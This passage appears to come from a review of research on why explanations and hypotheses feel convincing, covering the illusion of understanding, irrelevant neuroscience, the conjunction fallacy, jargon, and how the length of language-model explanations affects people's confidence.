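He concludes that scientists should largely ignore the feeling. The illusion of explanatory depth is good evidence for the first premise, at least among lay people. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding*, Ylikoski (2009) argues that philosophers should take seriously the possibility that scientists share this illusion.

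The second premise needs more support. A feeling can be open to bias and still occur more often with right answers than with wrong ones, and Laukkonen and colleagues reported in 2021 that moments of insight predicted correct solutions. Experiments with zippers cannot establish the feeling's cue validity for scientific hypotheses, meaning how well it indicates that a hypothesis is correct.

The third premise is reasonable for theories that scientists have tested, but it is little help in rating a new hypothesis, because there are no results yet to compare with the hypothesis's predictions.

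The philosophers Stephen Grimm and Henk de Regt give understanding a larger role, but they mainly value the ability to apply an explanation, which they consider part of understanding. Michael Strevens replies that this ability usually follows from understanding but isn't part of it. Either way, other people can test for the ability. Someone who understands the nurse hypothesis should be able to work out that, other things being equal, night nurses who sleep soundly during the day should make fewer errors than those who don't. Passing this test shows that they understand what the hypothesis implies, but not that the hypothesis is true.

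So the two sides disagree less about the feeling than it first seems. Grimm defends Trout's point against Linda Zagzebski, who holds that people always know when they understand. Zagzebski could reply that the illusion is not a counterexample because it concerns people who don't understand. But if those people feel just as sure as people who do, no one can tell from the feeling alone which group they are in.

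These summaries of the dispute come from Nguyen's *The seductions of clarity*, which objects that Trout's advice suits only people with unlimited time. Everyone else has more questions than they can investigate and needs a signal that they have thought enough about one of them. Nguyen supposes that a feeling of clarity is such a signal and a feeling of confusion is a signal to continue. The feeling of clarity can occur without understanding, so anyone who can produce it artificially can get people to stop investigating an explanation before they find its flaws.

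Nguyen also describes how to manufacture the feeling of understanding. Real understanding lets people sort new cases, see connections and produce explanations quickly, so a manipulator should offer a system of thought that makes all of these feel easy. A conspiracy theory does this by attributing every disagreement to the same hidden enemy. The system only has to seem clear until people stop investigating it, and a manipulator who doesn't care whether it is true is free to make it as clear as possible.

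Nguyen says the link between a sense of clarity and stopping inquiry is a supposition that needs more empirical work. He argues for it mainly by saying that it would explain several things at once, including the appeal of conspiracy theories and of simple numerical scores. That makes it a plausible hypothesis, but by his paper's own standards, a neat unifying explanation is a reason to keep checking.

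Clarity can mislead even when no one intends it to. Nguyen argues that well-meant systems can also become misleading, as when an organization adopts a metric for its accounts and people begin to treat it as the goal. Something similar could happen with machine-generated hypotheses. If developers keep whichever hypotheses or models get the highest ratings, and raters reward clarity, the output may become clearer without becoming more accurate.

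### Search engines and AI

People sometimes mistake knowledge they can get from others for their own. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) cites a study in which people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon said they understood it better themselves, although they had learned nothing about how it worked. Several other studies found that searching the internet for explanations led people to overestimate what they knew. Students who answered test questions with AI also overestimated their knowledge.

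Messeri and Crockett argue that scientists can make the same mistake. Researchers have more to read and analyse than they can manage, so they rely on other people's expertise, and they increasingly treat AI tools as another source of it. The tools appear objective, and their output is often simple, broad or numerical, qualities people like in explanations. A scientist whose model predicts a phenomenon with 97% accuracy may then believe they understand the phenomenon when they can only predict it.

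They describe two further illusions that would affect whole fields. In the *illusion of exploratory breadth*, scientists believe they are considering every testable hypothesis but consider only those that AI tools handle well. In the *illusion of objectivity*, they believe that a tool has no point of view, or represents all of them, although it reflects its training data and its developers. A laboratory that generates 500 hypotheses about nurses' errors and scores them with a model judge could suffer from both, because the number of hypotheses makes the search look thorough and the scores make the selection look neutral.

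Messeri and Crockett argue about what is likely to happen, and they did not run an experiment on scientists. The evidence about search engines and AI assistance comes from people judging their own knowledge, often on unfamiliar topics. A specialist using a tool in their own field might do better, and Messeri and Crockett call for research on how expertise affects the risk. They do not expect better models to remove the risk, because people may misplace more trust in more convincing tools.

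Successful predictions misled scientists long before AI. Shiffrin and colleagues describe how Isaac Newton, in the 1690s, correctly calculated which of three dice outcomes was the most probable, but then explained the result in words that would have given wrong answers to slight variants of the problem. Shiffrin and colleagues argue that mathematical models and computer simulations often strengthen the illusion of understanding, because precise and accurate predictions make it seem that the model has captured the causes.

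Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, replies that the illusion can be exposed well with formal models and with preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and planned analyses before seeing the data. Both sides may be right about different stages of the work. Writing a model forces its author to specify steps that a verbal account can skip, but once the model predicts well, the author is under less pressure to ask whether those steps are the real ones. When a hypothesis is presented in fluent prose and hasn't been tested, no one has specified its steps or checked its predictions.

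## Irrelevant neuroscience and other lower-level detail

Mentioning the brain can make an explanation seem to contain a mechanism when it doesn't. Suppose the hypothesis about nurses' errors claimed that broken sleep reduces working memory "through the circuitry of the prefrontal cortex". The added phrase only gives a location and doesn't explain how broken sleep reduces working memory. It is an example of *reductive detail*, information from a more fundamental science than the one the explanation belongs to.

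### Good and circular explanations

In 2008 the psychologist Deena Weisberg and four colleagues tested whether irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations more satisfying. They wrote four explanations for each of 18 findings from psychology. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, while bad ones merely restated it, as in the parody "People like dogs because they have a preference for domestic canines" from Discover Magazine's *Critiquing a Classic*. Both kinds appeared with and without neuroscience that, according to experts, added nothing to the explanation.

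One item concerned the "curse of knowledge": people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) gives the item's wording, slightly edited. In the good explanation, people "have trouble switching their point of view" and so project their own knowledge onto others. In the bad one, they "make more mistakes when they have to judge the knowledge of others". The neuroscience versions of both opened with "Brain scans indicate that this 'curse' happens because of the frontal lobe brain circuitry" and described this circuitry as involved in self-knowledge.

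Novices (81), students in a cognitive neuroscience class (22) and neuroscience experts (48) rated the explanations from −3 (very unsatisfying) to +3 (very satisfying). All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Väth and colleagues report that average ratings in the original study were 0.88 for good explanations and −0.28 for bad ones. Adding neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of the bad explanations but not the experts', and it lowered the experts' ratings of the good ones.

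### Brain images

Also in 2008, the psychologists McCabe and Castel reported that readers found research more credible when it came with an image of brain activity than when it came with a bar chart or no picture. In one of their invented articles, researchers concluded that watching television could improve mathematical skill, because television and arithmetic both activated the temporal lobe. The bar chart showed only the total activity in that lobe, while the brain image also showed the location of the activity, which looked similar for the two tasks. Readers therefore had some reason to find the image more convincing.

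Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, tried to build on this result but had trouble reproducing it. They then ran ten experiments with 1,971 people, using the news article that had produced McCabe and Castel's largest effect (*d* = 0.40). The article reported that brain scans can detect lies, and some participants saw it next to an image of frontal lobe activity. Participants rated their agreement with the article's conclusion from 1 to 4. After pooling the new data with the original data, Michael and colleagues estimated that the image raised agreement by 0.07 points (uncertainty range 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 points in McCabe and Castel's data alone.

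All ten experiments used the same article, so they estimate the effect precisely for that text but less certainly for brain images in general. But other laboratories, using other materials, also failed to find that brain images made readers think better of research.

To check whether people had simply grown wary of neuroscience since 2008, Michael and colleagues also repeated the experiment with written neuroscience five times, using bad explanations. Across these studies and the original, the neuroscience raised satisfaction by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, with a range from 0.23 to 0.57. That is 6.7% of the scale's full length, compared with 2.4% for the image.

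Brain images do surprisingly little to persuade people, given that a photograph of a celebrity can make a claim about that person seem truer. Eryn Newman and Maryanne Garry worked on both sets of experiments, and their team suggests that pictures help when people can connect them to something they already know. A reader who doesn't know what the frontal lobes do may get nothing useful from a scan. The team also suggests that the article's discussion of brain scans had already swayed readers, so the picture could add little. In a 2015 experiment by Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, irrelevant neuroscience text improved ratings and adding a brain image made no further difference, which fits both ideas.

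### Separating neuroscience from length

In the 2008 experiment, the explanations with neuroscience were always longer than those without. People tend to prefer longer explanations, so length alone might have produced the result. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues addressed this by padding the plain explanations, and found that superfluous social psychology didn't raise ratings as superfluous neuroscience did. But padding can also lower ratings if readers notice that it is irrelevant.

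In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) therefore varied length separately from the presence of neuroscience. For four of the original findings, they wrote longer plain explanations and shorter explanations with neuroscience. They then randomly assigned 204 undergraduates and 177 online workers to one of the four combinations of length and neuroscience. Each person rated one explanation of each finding, some good and some bad.

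| Comparison | Average ratings (−3 to +3) | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Short and long | 0.12 and 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Without and with neuroscience | 0.11 and 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Bad and good | −0.13 and 0.58 | 0.71 |

Length and neuroscience had separate effects of about the same size, and neither was large. With a standard deviation of nearly 1.8 points, the neuroscience effect was a *d* of roughly 0.13, about a third the size of the effect of having a real explanation.

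Not every later experiment has controlled for length. In a study of popular articles about education, the articles with extra neuroscience were also longer and had more pictures. The British Psychological Society pointed out that readers might have found them more credible for their length and pictures rather than their neuroscience.

The effect also depended on which finding was being explained. In the 2015 study, adding neuroscience clearly helped explanations of two of the four findings, made little difference for the third, and slightly but not reliably hurt for the fourth. For the third, the neuroscience was in a separate sentence, and some participants in a later experiment complained that the explanation never connected the frontal lobes to the finding. Neuroscience may be more persuasive as part of a causal claim, such as that the parietal lobe governs babies' expectations, than in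 a remark that readers can ignore.

In a second experiment, participants saw a good and a bad explanation side by side and could choose either or call them equal. They chose the good one on 63.5% of trials when neither contained neuroscience, 72.0% when both did, and 51.7% when only the bad one did. Neuroscience therefore misled participants, mostly the undergraduates, when it appeared only in the bad explanation, but not when it appeared in both. In a batch of generated hypotheses, those that mention the brain could gain the same advantage over those that don't.

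A third experiment compared plain references to neuroscience, such as "brain scans", with technical ones, such as "fMRI scans". Explanations with either wording were rated equally well, and both were rated better than explanations without neuroscience. The comparison between the two wordings is sound, but the ratings of explanations without neuroscience came from participants in the first experiment, so people weren't randomly assigned to see neuroscience or not.

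### What the pooled studies show

Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy*, describe the effects of neuroscience on laypeople as typically small or moderate, and add that it doesn't improve their understanding. Their meta-analysis pooled 60 experiments from 28 publications, with about 13,800 participants. It found a mild average effect that chance is very unlikely to explain, but also substantial *heterogeneity*, meaning that the results differed by more than chance would produce. The average is therefore a poor guide to the effect of neuroscience in any particular text.

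Some of the variation comes from study design. The effect was stronger when the same people rated material with and without neuroscience than when separate groups did. People who see both can compare them, so the brain detail stands out. They may also guess what the experimenter is looking for.

In the 2008 study, students in the neuroscience class were more attracted to irrelevant neuroscience than novices were, and Weisberg and colleagues later suggested that introductory teaching might make the effect worse. But the study's design could account for some or all of the difference between the groups. Because the class was small, each student rated explanations both with and without neuroscience, while each novice saw only one kind.

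Effects were also stronger on satisfaction and felt understanding than on convincingness or the verdicts of mock jurors. Bennett and McLaughlin hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs confirming, but there is a plausible reason for the difference. A satisfaction rating concerns only the explanation, which the experimenter has changed, while a verdict also depends on the other evidence, the law and what the juror already believes. A more satisfying explanation would therefore affect a verdict less. The same should apply to judgments of whether a hypothesis is true.

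Most of these experiments also differ from the task of rating an untested hypothesis. In the explanation studies, participants judged only how well a text explained a real finding, and at least one team told them that the findings came from solid, replicable research.

The most informative recent replication began as a teaching exercise at the University of Göttingen. Between 2008 and 2022, a lecturer had 887 biology and biochemistry students each rate one version of the curse-of-knowledge item on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed that of the bad one, from −0.04 to 0.07. Results varied greatly between classes, and the preference for the good explanation without neuroscience became clear only after about 400 ratings. A study the size of the 2008 neuroscience class could easily have found the opposite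 preference.

Väth and colleagues then recruited people online, from those without a high-school diploma to neuroscience professors, and analysed 1,624 ratings from 430 of them. Adding neuroscience to an explanation raised the ratings given by people with less expertise, and the effect shrank as expertise rose. Unlike the original study, theirs found no clear sign that neuroscience helped bad explanations more than good ones. Average ratings also differed among the 18 findings being explained by about as much as they differed between good and bad explanations, so researchers who use only a few findings may mistake the peculiarities of those findings for a general rule.

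Väth and colleagues may have weakened the effect by changing the materials to put the neuroscience in a separate sentence in every item. They did this to keep the rest of the explanation the same, which makes the comparison cleaner, but this arrangement seemed to help readers dismiss the neuroscience in 2015.

### Detail from the next science down

If people like neuroscience in explanations of psychology because it comes from a more fundamental field, they should also like chemistry in explanations of biology. *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, by Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, tested this with 24 findings from six fields, ranked from least to most fundamental: social science, psychology, neuroscience, biology, chemistry and physics. Each explanation either used only terms from its own field or included a detail from the next more fundamental one. In physics, the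 detail concerned smaller particles or more basic forces. Experts confirmed that the details explained nothing further, and the versions with and without them differed in length by at most four words.

One of the biology items asked why male anole lizards bob their heads more when other males are nearby. The good explanation was that the males are defending their territory and the bobbing is a sign of aggression. The bad one was that they are seeking mates and that bobbing is common in the mating season. The chemical detail was the same in both and linked aggressive behaviour to testosterone and other hormones.

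The 259 participants rated explanations with lower-level detail 1.26 on average, compared with 1.04 for those without it. The difference in ratings between good and bad explanations was more than five times as large. In a 2016 paper, the team called the effect of lower-level detail a "reductive allure", a general liking for explanations that refer to a more fundamental science.

The evidence that the effect is general is weaker than its name suggests. When each science was analysed separately, the added detail produced a statistically significant gain only in psychology. Neuroscience, biology, chemistry and physics showed gains that were not significant. In social science, adding detail from psychology lowered the average from 1.13 to 0.90.

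### Competing explanations

Psychologists have proposed several causes for the appeal of neuroscience, and the results so far favour some over others.

| Proposed cause | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No effect between texts of equal length | The effect remains |
| Liking for reduction | A gain from the next field down in every science | A gain overall, but a loss in social science |
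| Naive dualism | A gain only when the brain explains the mind | The clearest gain is in psychology, with weaker signs elsewhere |
| Prestige | A gain when the added science has higher standing | Mixed |

*Naive dualism* is the everyday assumption that the mind is separate from the brain. In one study, people imagined a machine that could copy every cell of a person. They typically expected the copy to have the original's scars, but were less sure that it would have the original's memories. Someone who thinks this way may find it surprising, and therefore impressive, that a mental event has a counterpart in the brain. But naive dualism can't explain why adding chemistry would make an explanation in biology seem better.

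Hopkins and colleagues examined prestige by having participants rate each science for rigour, the gap between experts and novices, and social standing. Neuroscience came first, ahead of physics. But borrowed prestige alone does not account for how people rated the explanations. Ratings tended to rise when biology was added to explanations in neuroscience, even though biology ranked lower. They fell when psychology was added to explanations in social science, even though psychology ranked higher.

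A preference for reductive explanations doesn't easily explain that fall either. The fall makes more sense if people also doubt that psychology is a real science, as several surveys suggest. A psychological detail would then add little for them, and they would welcome anything that made a psychological explanation sound more like biology. A modest preference for reduction combined with some doubt about psychology fits the results better than any single cause, although there is little evidence for the preference outside psychology.

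Weisberg and colleagues also suggest that readers may take the brain activity to be an additional cause. An explanation with two causes seems to offer more than an explanation with one, even if the second cause only redescribes the first.

### Was the detail really irrelevant?

The experts judged whether the added detail explained the finding. But readers can also infer things from a text beyond what it explains, and these inferences may give them good reason to raise their ratings.

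In the lizard item, for example, the bad explanation never mentions aggression, which is the real reason for the head-bobbing. The supposedly irrelevant sentence about testosterone does, so an attentive reader could work out the right answer from it. The good explanation already contains the answer, so the same sentence is redundant there. Similarly, in the curse-of-knowledge item, the reference to circuits for self-knowledge is a clue that people's own knowledge interferes with their judgment. Clues of this kind would help bad explanations more than good ones, which is the pattern that Hopkins and colleagues found in biology and psychology. Two items can't show how common the problem is, but they suggest that some of the measured effect was reasonable inference.

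Readers may also take a mention of brain scans to mean that someone ran an extra study and that two lines of evidence now support the explanation. One participant in the 2015 choice experiment wrote that "brain scans and timing seem more accurate". The six-science study partly answers this objection. Its sentence about testosterone states general knowledge and doesn't imply that anyone measured hormones in these lizards, yet details from lower-level sciences still raised ratings on average.

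In 2018, Weisberg and colleagues left out the explanations, so hidden clues or flaws in their wording could not have caused any preference the study found. They gave 82 people short descriptions of findings and asked which of six methods, such as analysing neural activity or human behaviour, could help scientists explain each one. People mostly chose methods from the finding's own field or the next field down, and they were somewhat more inclined to step down from psychology to neuroscience than between other fields.

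But the preference may also be correct. Measuring brain activity often helps to explain behaviour, so a person who believes this has some reason to credit an explanation that seems to rest on such measurements. The method-choice study therefore addresses the objection about clues in the text but doesn't rule out that readers were inferring extra evidence. Whether they should infer it depends on how reliably brain language in ordinary texts indicates such evidence (its cue validity), which none of these experiments measured. The inference is weaker for generated hypotheses, because a language model can mention the frontal lobes without any brain measurements to support the hypothesis.

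## Added detail, length and causal stories

A phrase about the prefrontal cortex gives the hypothesis about nurses' errors one more way to be wrong, because that part of the brain might have nothing to do with the errors. Any detail that makes a definite claim, such as "through reduced working memory" or "mostly after 4 a.m.", likewise rules out some of the circumstances in which the plainer hypothesis would be true. Yet people often find the more detailed claim easier to believe.

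### The conjunction rule

For any two claims A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A),

because whenever both are true, A is true. This is the *conjunction rule*, and it holds however closely A and B are connected. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, reported that people's judgments break it in many settings, including their own professions.

In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of US-Soviet relations that year. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

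In another study, 103 physicians ranked symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. One patient had blood clots in the lung, which typically cause shortness of breath but very rarely partial paralysis. Physicians tended to rank "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" above "partial paralysis". Over five such problems, an average of 91% broke the rule that a combination can't be more likely than either of its parts, when both options were on the list.

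The best-known problem describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about social justice as a student. In one version, 85% of 142 undergraduates thought she was more likely to be "a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" than "a bank teller". Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge how well each description fits their picture of Linda, and that adding feminism improves the fit.

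### Did people misread the question?

A reader who sees both options might take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. On that reading, preferring the longer option doesn't violate the rules of probability. Tversky and Kahneman tried several ways to prevent this reading.

| Task | Share breaking the rule |
|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 85% |
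| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 82% |
| Rate them, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to "bank teller" | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on | 56% |
| Rate each from 1 to 9 (graduate students with statistics training) | 36% |

The misreading may explain some of the original result, but it doesn't fit the professionals' answers well. When the researchers asked 62 physicians, 60 said they had taken each symptom to be one among several. Each forecaster saw only one version and so, as the online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, had no reason to read "suspension" as "suspension but no invasion".

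People may also understand "probable" differently from mathematicians. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 broke the rule. When the students paraphrased "probability" for someone with limited German, only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical. The most common paraphrase was "possibility". In a second study, some students first rated how typical Linda was of each category, so that they would not read the probability question as another question about typicality. The share who broke the rule fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who thought aloud. In a third study, 20 students estimated how many women out of 200 fitted each description, and none broke the rule.

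This objection is fairly strong for ratings of research hypotheses, because "plausible" is even vaguer than "probable". A rater who calls a detailed hypothesis more plausible may mean only that it makes a more coherent story.

A person choosing a bet wants to win, whatever they think "probable" means. Bonini, Tentori and Osherson (2004), in *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, had people bet on future events and reminded them that both events in a combination had to happen for the bet to pay. People still frequently broke the conjunction rule. The reminder also addresses the objection that "and" can have a looser meaning in ordinary speech, as in "she invited friends and colleagues". Tentori and Crupi (2012), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, ran two more experiments on the word and reported that the results contradicted the claim that its ambiguity explains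 the error.

*What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, a review of this debate, concludes that misreadings inflated the original error rates but that a suitable scenario can still produce errors in more than half of judgments, even with careful wording. Psychologists design these scenarios to produce the error, so this rate isn't an estimate of how often people make it in ordinary life.

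### Which details persuade

Adding a detail that is merely probable has less effect than adding one that the evidence supports. In an experiment that Katya Tentori and colleagues published in 2013, people read that O. has a degree in violin performance and then chose the most probable of three statements: that O. is an expert mountaineer, that O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons, or that O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella. Most people thought O. was more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons. Yet 83% of the wrong answers included music lessons, which the violin degree supports.

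Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2008) had already developed the idea behind this experiment in *Probability, confirmation, and the conjunction fallacy*, that people respond to how strongly the evidence supports the added detail. In Bayesian terms, they pay attention to the likelihood ratio and neglect the prior odds. If so, a detail that matches the background facts in a research prompt will be especially persuasive, and a language model can easily find such details there.

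Causes and motives can have the same effect. Tversky and Kahneman described a suspect under police investigation and had students rank what he might have done. "Killed one of his employees" ranked higher with "to prevent him from talking to the police" added, although the suspect could have had other motives. They found that adding a cause or motive tended to make an event seem more likely when it explained the event reasonably well, seemed fairly likely and was not the first thing to come to mind. A well-chosen mechanism in a research hypothesis would often meet all three conditions.

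### A chain of five links

Suppose that someone spells out the nurse hypothesis in five steps. Night shifts break up nurses' sleep, broken sleep reduces working memory, the reduction lasts into the next shift, it makes nurses lose track of doses, and they fail to notice before giving the drug. If each step has a probability of 0.8 given that the earlier ones are true, the probability of the whole chain is

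0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

So the full account is probably false even though each step is probably true. Each step would need a probability of about 0.87 for the full account to have an even chance of being true. Each 0.8 is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps are true, so the calculation doesn't assume that the steps are independent.

A reader who judges the chain by its typical step will estimate its probability at closer to 0.8. Earlier research that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed found that people generally overestimate the probability of combined events, even when they don't rate the combination as more likely than one of its parts. Violations of the conjunction rule are therefore only the most obvious cases of a more common error.

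The detailed version can still be a good hypothesis despite its low probability. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a forecast of 6% to 9% inflation can be more valuable than one of 3% to 12%, although it is less likely to be right. Similarly, the five-step account gives researchers five things to test, which is a reason to pursue it but doesn't make it more likely to be true.

The probability of 0.33 also applies only to this chain. Broken sleep could cause errors in another way, such as by slowing reactions, so the probability that it causes them at all may be much higher.

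### When a mechanism is evidence

"A causes B through M" can never be more probable than "A causes B", because the first claim includes the second. But learning that M is a workable mechanism can make both claims more probable.

Suppose a rater first gives a probability of 0.30 to the claim that broken sleep causes the nurses' extra errors. The rater then learns of experiments in which broken sleep reduced working memory and reduced working memory led to more dosing mistakes. If such results are twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds double from 0.43 to 0.86, and the probability rises to 0.46. Suppose the rater also thinks that if broken sleep causes the errors, there is a 70% chance it does so through working memory. The more detailed claim, that broken sleep causes the errors through working memory, then has a probability of 0.46 × 0.70, or about 0.32.

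That is higher than the 0.30 the rater first gave the general claim. It doesn't break the conjunction rule, because the rule applies to claims judged on the same information, and the general claim is now at 0.46.

Something similar may have happened in Istanbul. No forecaster broke the rule, since none judged both statements. The words "invasion of Poland" may have reminded some of them of a route to a diplomatic crisis that the other group hadn't considered. If so, the error was the other group's low estimate. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* makes a related point about Linda. Participants know little about her and the experimenters may know more, so the options could seem informative.

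This defence has limits, because it was the experiments that raised the probability in the example, and a sentence that merely proposes working memory as the mechanism reports none. The sentence may still remind a rater of real evidence, but the rater should then be able to describe that evidence.

A rater can keep the claims apart by answering two questions:

1. Given everything I know, including what I have just read, how probable is it that broken sleep causes the extra errors by any route?
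2. If it does, how probable is it that reduced working memory is the route?

The general claim's score is the answer to the first question, and the detailed claim's score is the product of the two answers, so the detailed claim can't score higher than the general one. The second question should also specify whether working memory has to account for all of the effect or only some of it, since the answers could differ a lot.

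Some experimental evidence supports breaking up the judgment. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be larger than the first, but 65% of the students made it larger. Only 31% did so if they first estimated the percentage of men over 55. Asking for numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages reduced the error rate to 25%, and both changes together reduced it to 11%.

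### Explaining, imagining and unpacking

Tešić and Hahn's observation that explanations raise confidence in the events they explain also applies to events that haven't happened. In experiments on the *explanation bias*, participants explain how a hypothetical outcome could come about, or just imagine it. According to Edward Hirt and a co-author, they consistently judge the outcome more likely afterwards than people who did neither.

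Derek Koehler argued in a 1991 review that this happens because people temporarily assume the outcome is true in order to explain it. While doing so, they look for evidence that fits, interpret what they find accordingly, and neglect the alternatives. Participants in these experiments invent the explanation themselves and receive no new facts, so their extra confidence is hard to defend as a response to evidence. By the same reasoning, reviewers who had to answer "How might this mechanism work?" on a review form just before giving a score could give a higher one.

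Koehler and Tversky later proposed *support theory* (1994), which holds that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. In the theory, the judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)],

where s is the strength of the support a person finds for each description. Listing the possibilities that a description covers, called *unpacking*, tends to increase its support.

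In the Linda experiments, for example, separate groups rated how likely the statements were on a nine-point scale. "Bank teller" averaged 3.3, and "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" averaged 3.9. These two statements cover the same cases, but the longer one mentions a possibility that suits Linda. "Bank teller and active in the feminist movement" averaged 4.5.

Unpacking a hypothesis, unlike adding a link to a causal chain, leaves its true probability unchanged. Suppose a reader finds 4 units of support for "sleep problems" as the cause of the nurses' errors and 6 for "something else", which gives sleep problems a judged probability of 0.40. If the text lists short sleep, broken sleep and sleep at the wrong time of day, the support might rise to 6 and the judged probability to 0.50. Replacing "something else" with understaffing, workload and haste would lower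 the judged probability again. Writers usually describe their own hypothesis in full and group its rivals as "other factors", so the comparison favours their hypothesis.

### Extra causes, empty labels and empty reasons

Weisberg and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues in which people preferred explanations with more causes. This preference is a mistake only if people take completeness as a sign of truth. The claim that broken sleep and understaffing both contribute to the nurses' errors is less likely to be true than the claim that broken sleep contributes, but if it is true, it may be a better explanation because it is more complete.

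Added words can make an explanation more appealing even when they make no new causal claim. Weisberg and colleagues also cite research by Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, who found that people prefer explanations that include an empty label. An example would be saying that nurses make more errors at night because of "nocturnal dosing syndrome", where the name means only that they make more errors at night. In ordinary life such a label may be a fair clue that a condition is real, since people tend to name conditions they have seen repeatedly, but it stops being one when a language model can invent a name for anything.

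The classic evidence on empty reasons comes from a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz. People at a photocopier were more willing to let someone go first if that person gave a reason, even one as empty as "because I have to make copies". The empty reason helped only when the request was small. The experiment is weak evidence about whether empty reasons make claims seem true, because people can agree to do a stranger a favour without believing anything new.

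### Longer answers from language models

In the neuroscience studies, people found longer explanations more satisfying whether or not the explanations mentioned the brain. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether length also affects people's confidence that a model's answer is correct. They gave 179 people answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions. Each answer expressed low, medium or high confidence and came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none.

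People rated answers as more likely to be correct when they came with a short explanation than with none, and more likely still when the explanation was long. But the explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. For a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, people were more confident in the correct one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, where chance would give 50%. The analysis favoured there being no real difference between long explanations and none.

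The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of length. The researchers got short explanations by telling the model to use as few words as possible, so the long ones probably also contained more reasons. Specialists might have made better use of the extra text, because most participants knew little about the subjects. When those answering multiple-choice questions rejected the model's answer, they were right only 33% of the time.

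Newer studies give a mixed picture, partly because they measure different things:

- *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adding explanations made people more confident and more likely to adopt the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong.
- In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI advice, explanations made no difference to people's confidence in their own decisions.
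- *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) found that output length alone didn't reliably change how accurately people answered. What mattered was whether the model's explanation was correct.
- In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), tailoring answers to the user made them 21 words longer. Length didn't predict how much people's confidence changed, but because tailoring and length changed together, the analysis can't separate them.

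The fact-checking result most directly challenges the idea that any explanation raises confidence. But average confidence was already above 5.5 on a seven-point scale in every condition, which left limited room for a rise. The accuracy finding is compatible with Steyvers and colleagues' result, since longer text can make people surer without changing how often they are right.

People may not read the extra text. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes participants who missed an attention test hidden in an explanation, apparently because they didn't read closely when the AI agreed with their first choice. A long explanation could therefore reassure people who haven't read it closely.

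The content of the extra text can also matter. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who didn't know how to solve a problem were less likely to accept a model's wrong answer when the explanation gave points for and against the answer than when it summarized the model's reasoning. Their overall accuracy was similar with both kinds of explanation.

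## Jargon, mathematics and confident wording

People tend to believe statements that are easy to read, yet many writers make their prose harder on purpose. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) reports that 86.4% of 110 Stanford undergraduates admitted to complicating the language of an essay to make it sound more valid or intelligent. His experiments suggest that this usually has the opposite effect. But other researchers have found that an irrelevant equation can make research look better, and that people see depth in randomly generated sentences.

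Trust in the author might explain why difficult writing sometimes impresses readers. In *The Guru Effect*, Sperber observes that readers of intellectual gurus often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp", although they usually count obscurity as a flaw. A reader who already thinks the author is brilliant can assume that the text makes sense and that they have failed to understand it. Sperber argues that this overappreciation can get out of control when it spreads through a population.

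Difficulty might also impress readers who can't check the content. A hospital manager with no training in statistics can't tell whether an equation about nurses' errors is relevant, and may learn from it only that the author can handle equations. Or difficulty may improve ratings of quality or depth but not of truth.

### Needlessly long words

Oppenheimer took excerpts from six personal statements by applicants to graduate programmes in English. He replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest suitable synonym in a word processor's thesaurus, and also made a milder version in which he replaced only every third such word. About 70 students each read one excerpt and rated their decision on whether to admit the applicant from −7 (a confident rejection) to 7 (a confident acceptance). The originals averaged 0.67, the milder rewrites −0.17 and the full rewrites −2.1.

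A thesaurus can suggest the wrong word, so the rewrites may have been worse essays. To check this, Oppenheimer reversed the procedure on a wordy sociology abstract, replacing words of nine or more letters with shorter ones. Readers rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7 for the simplified version and 4.26 for the original, although clumsy substitutions should have lowered the simplified version's rating.

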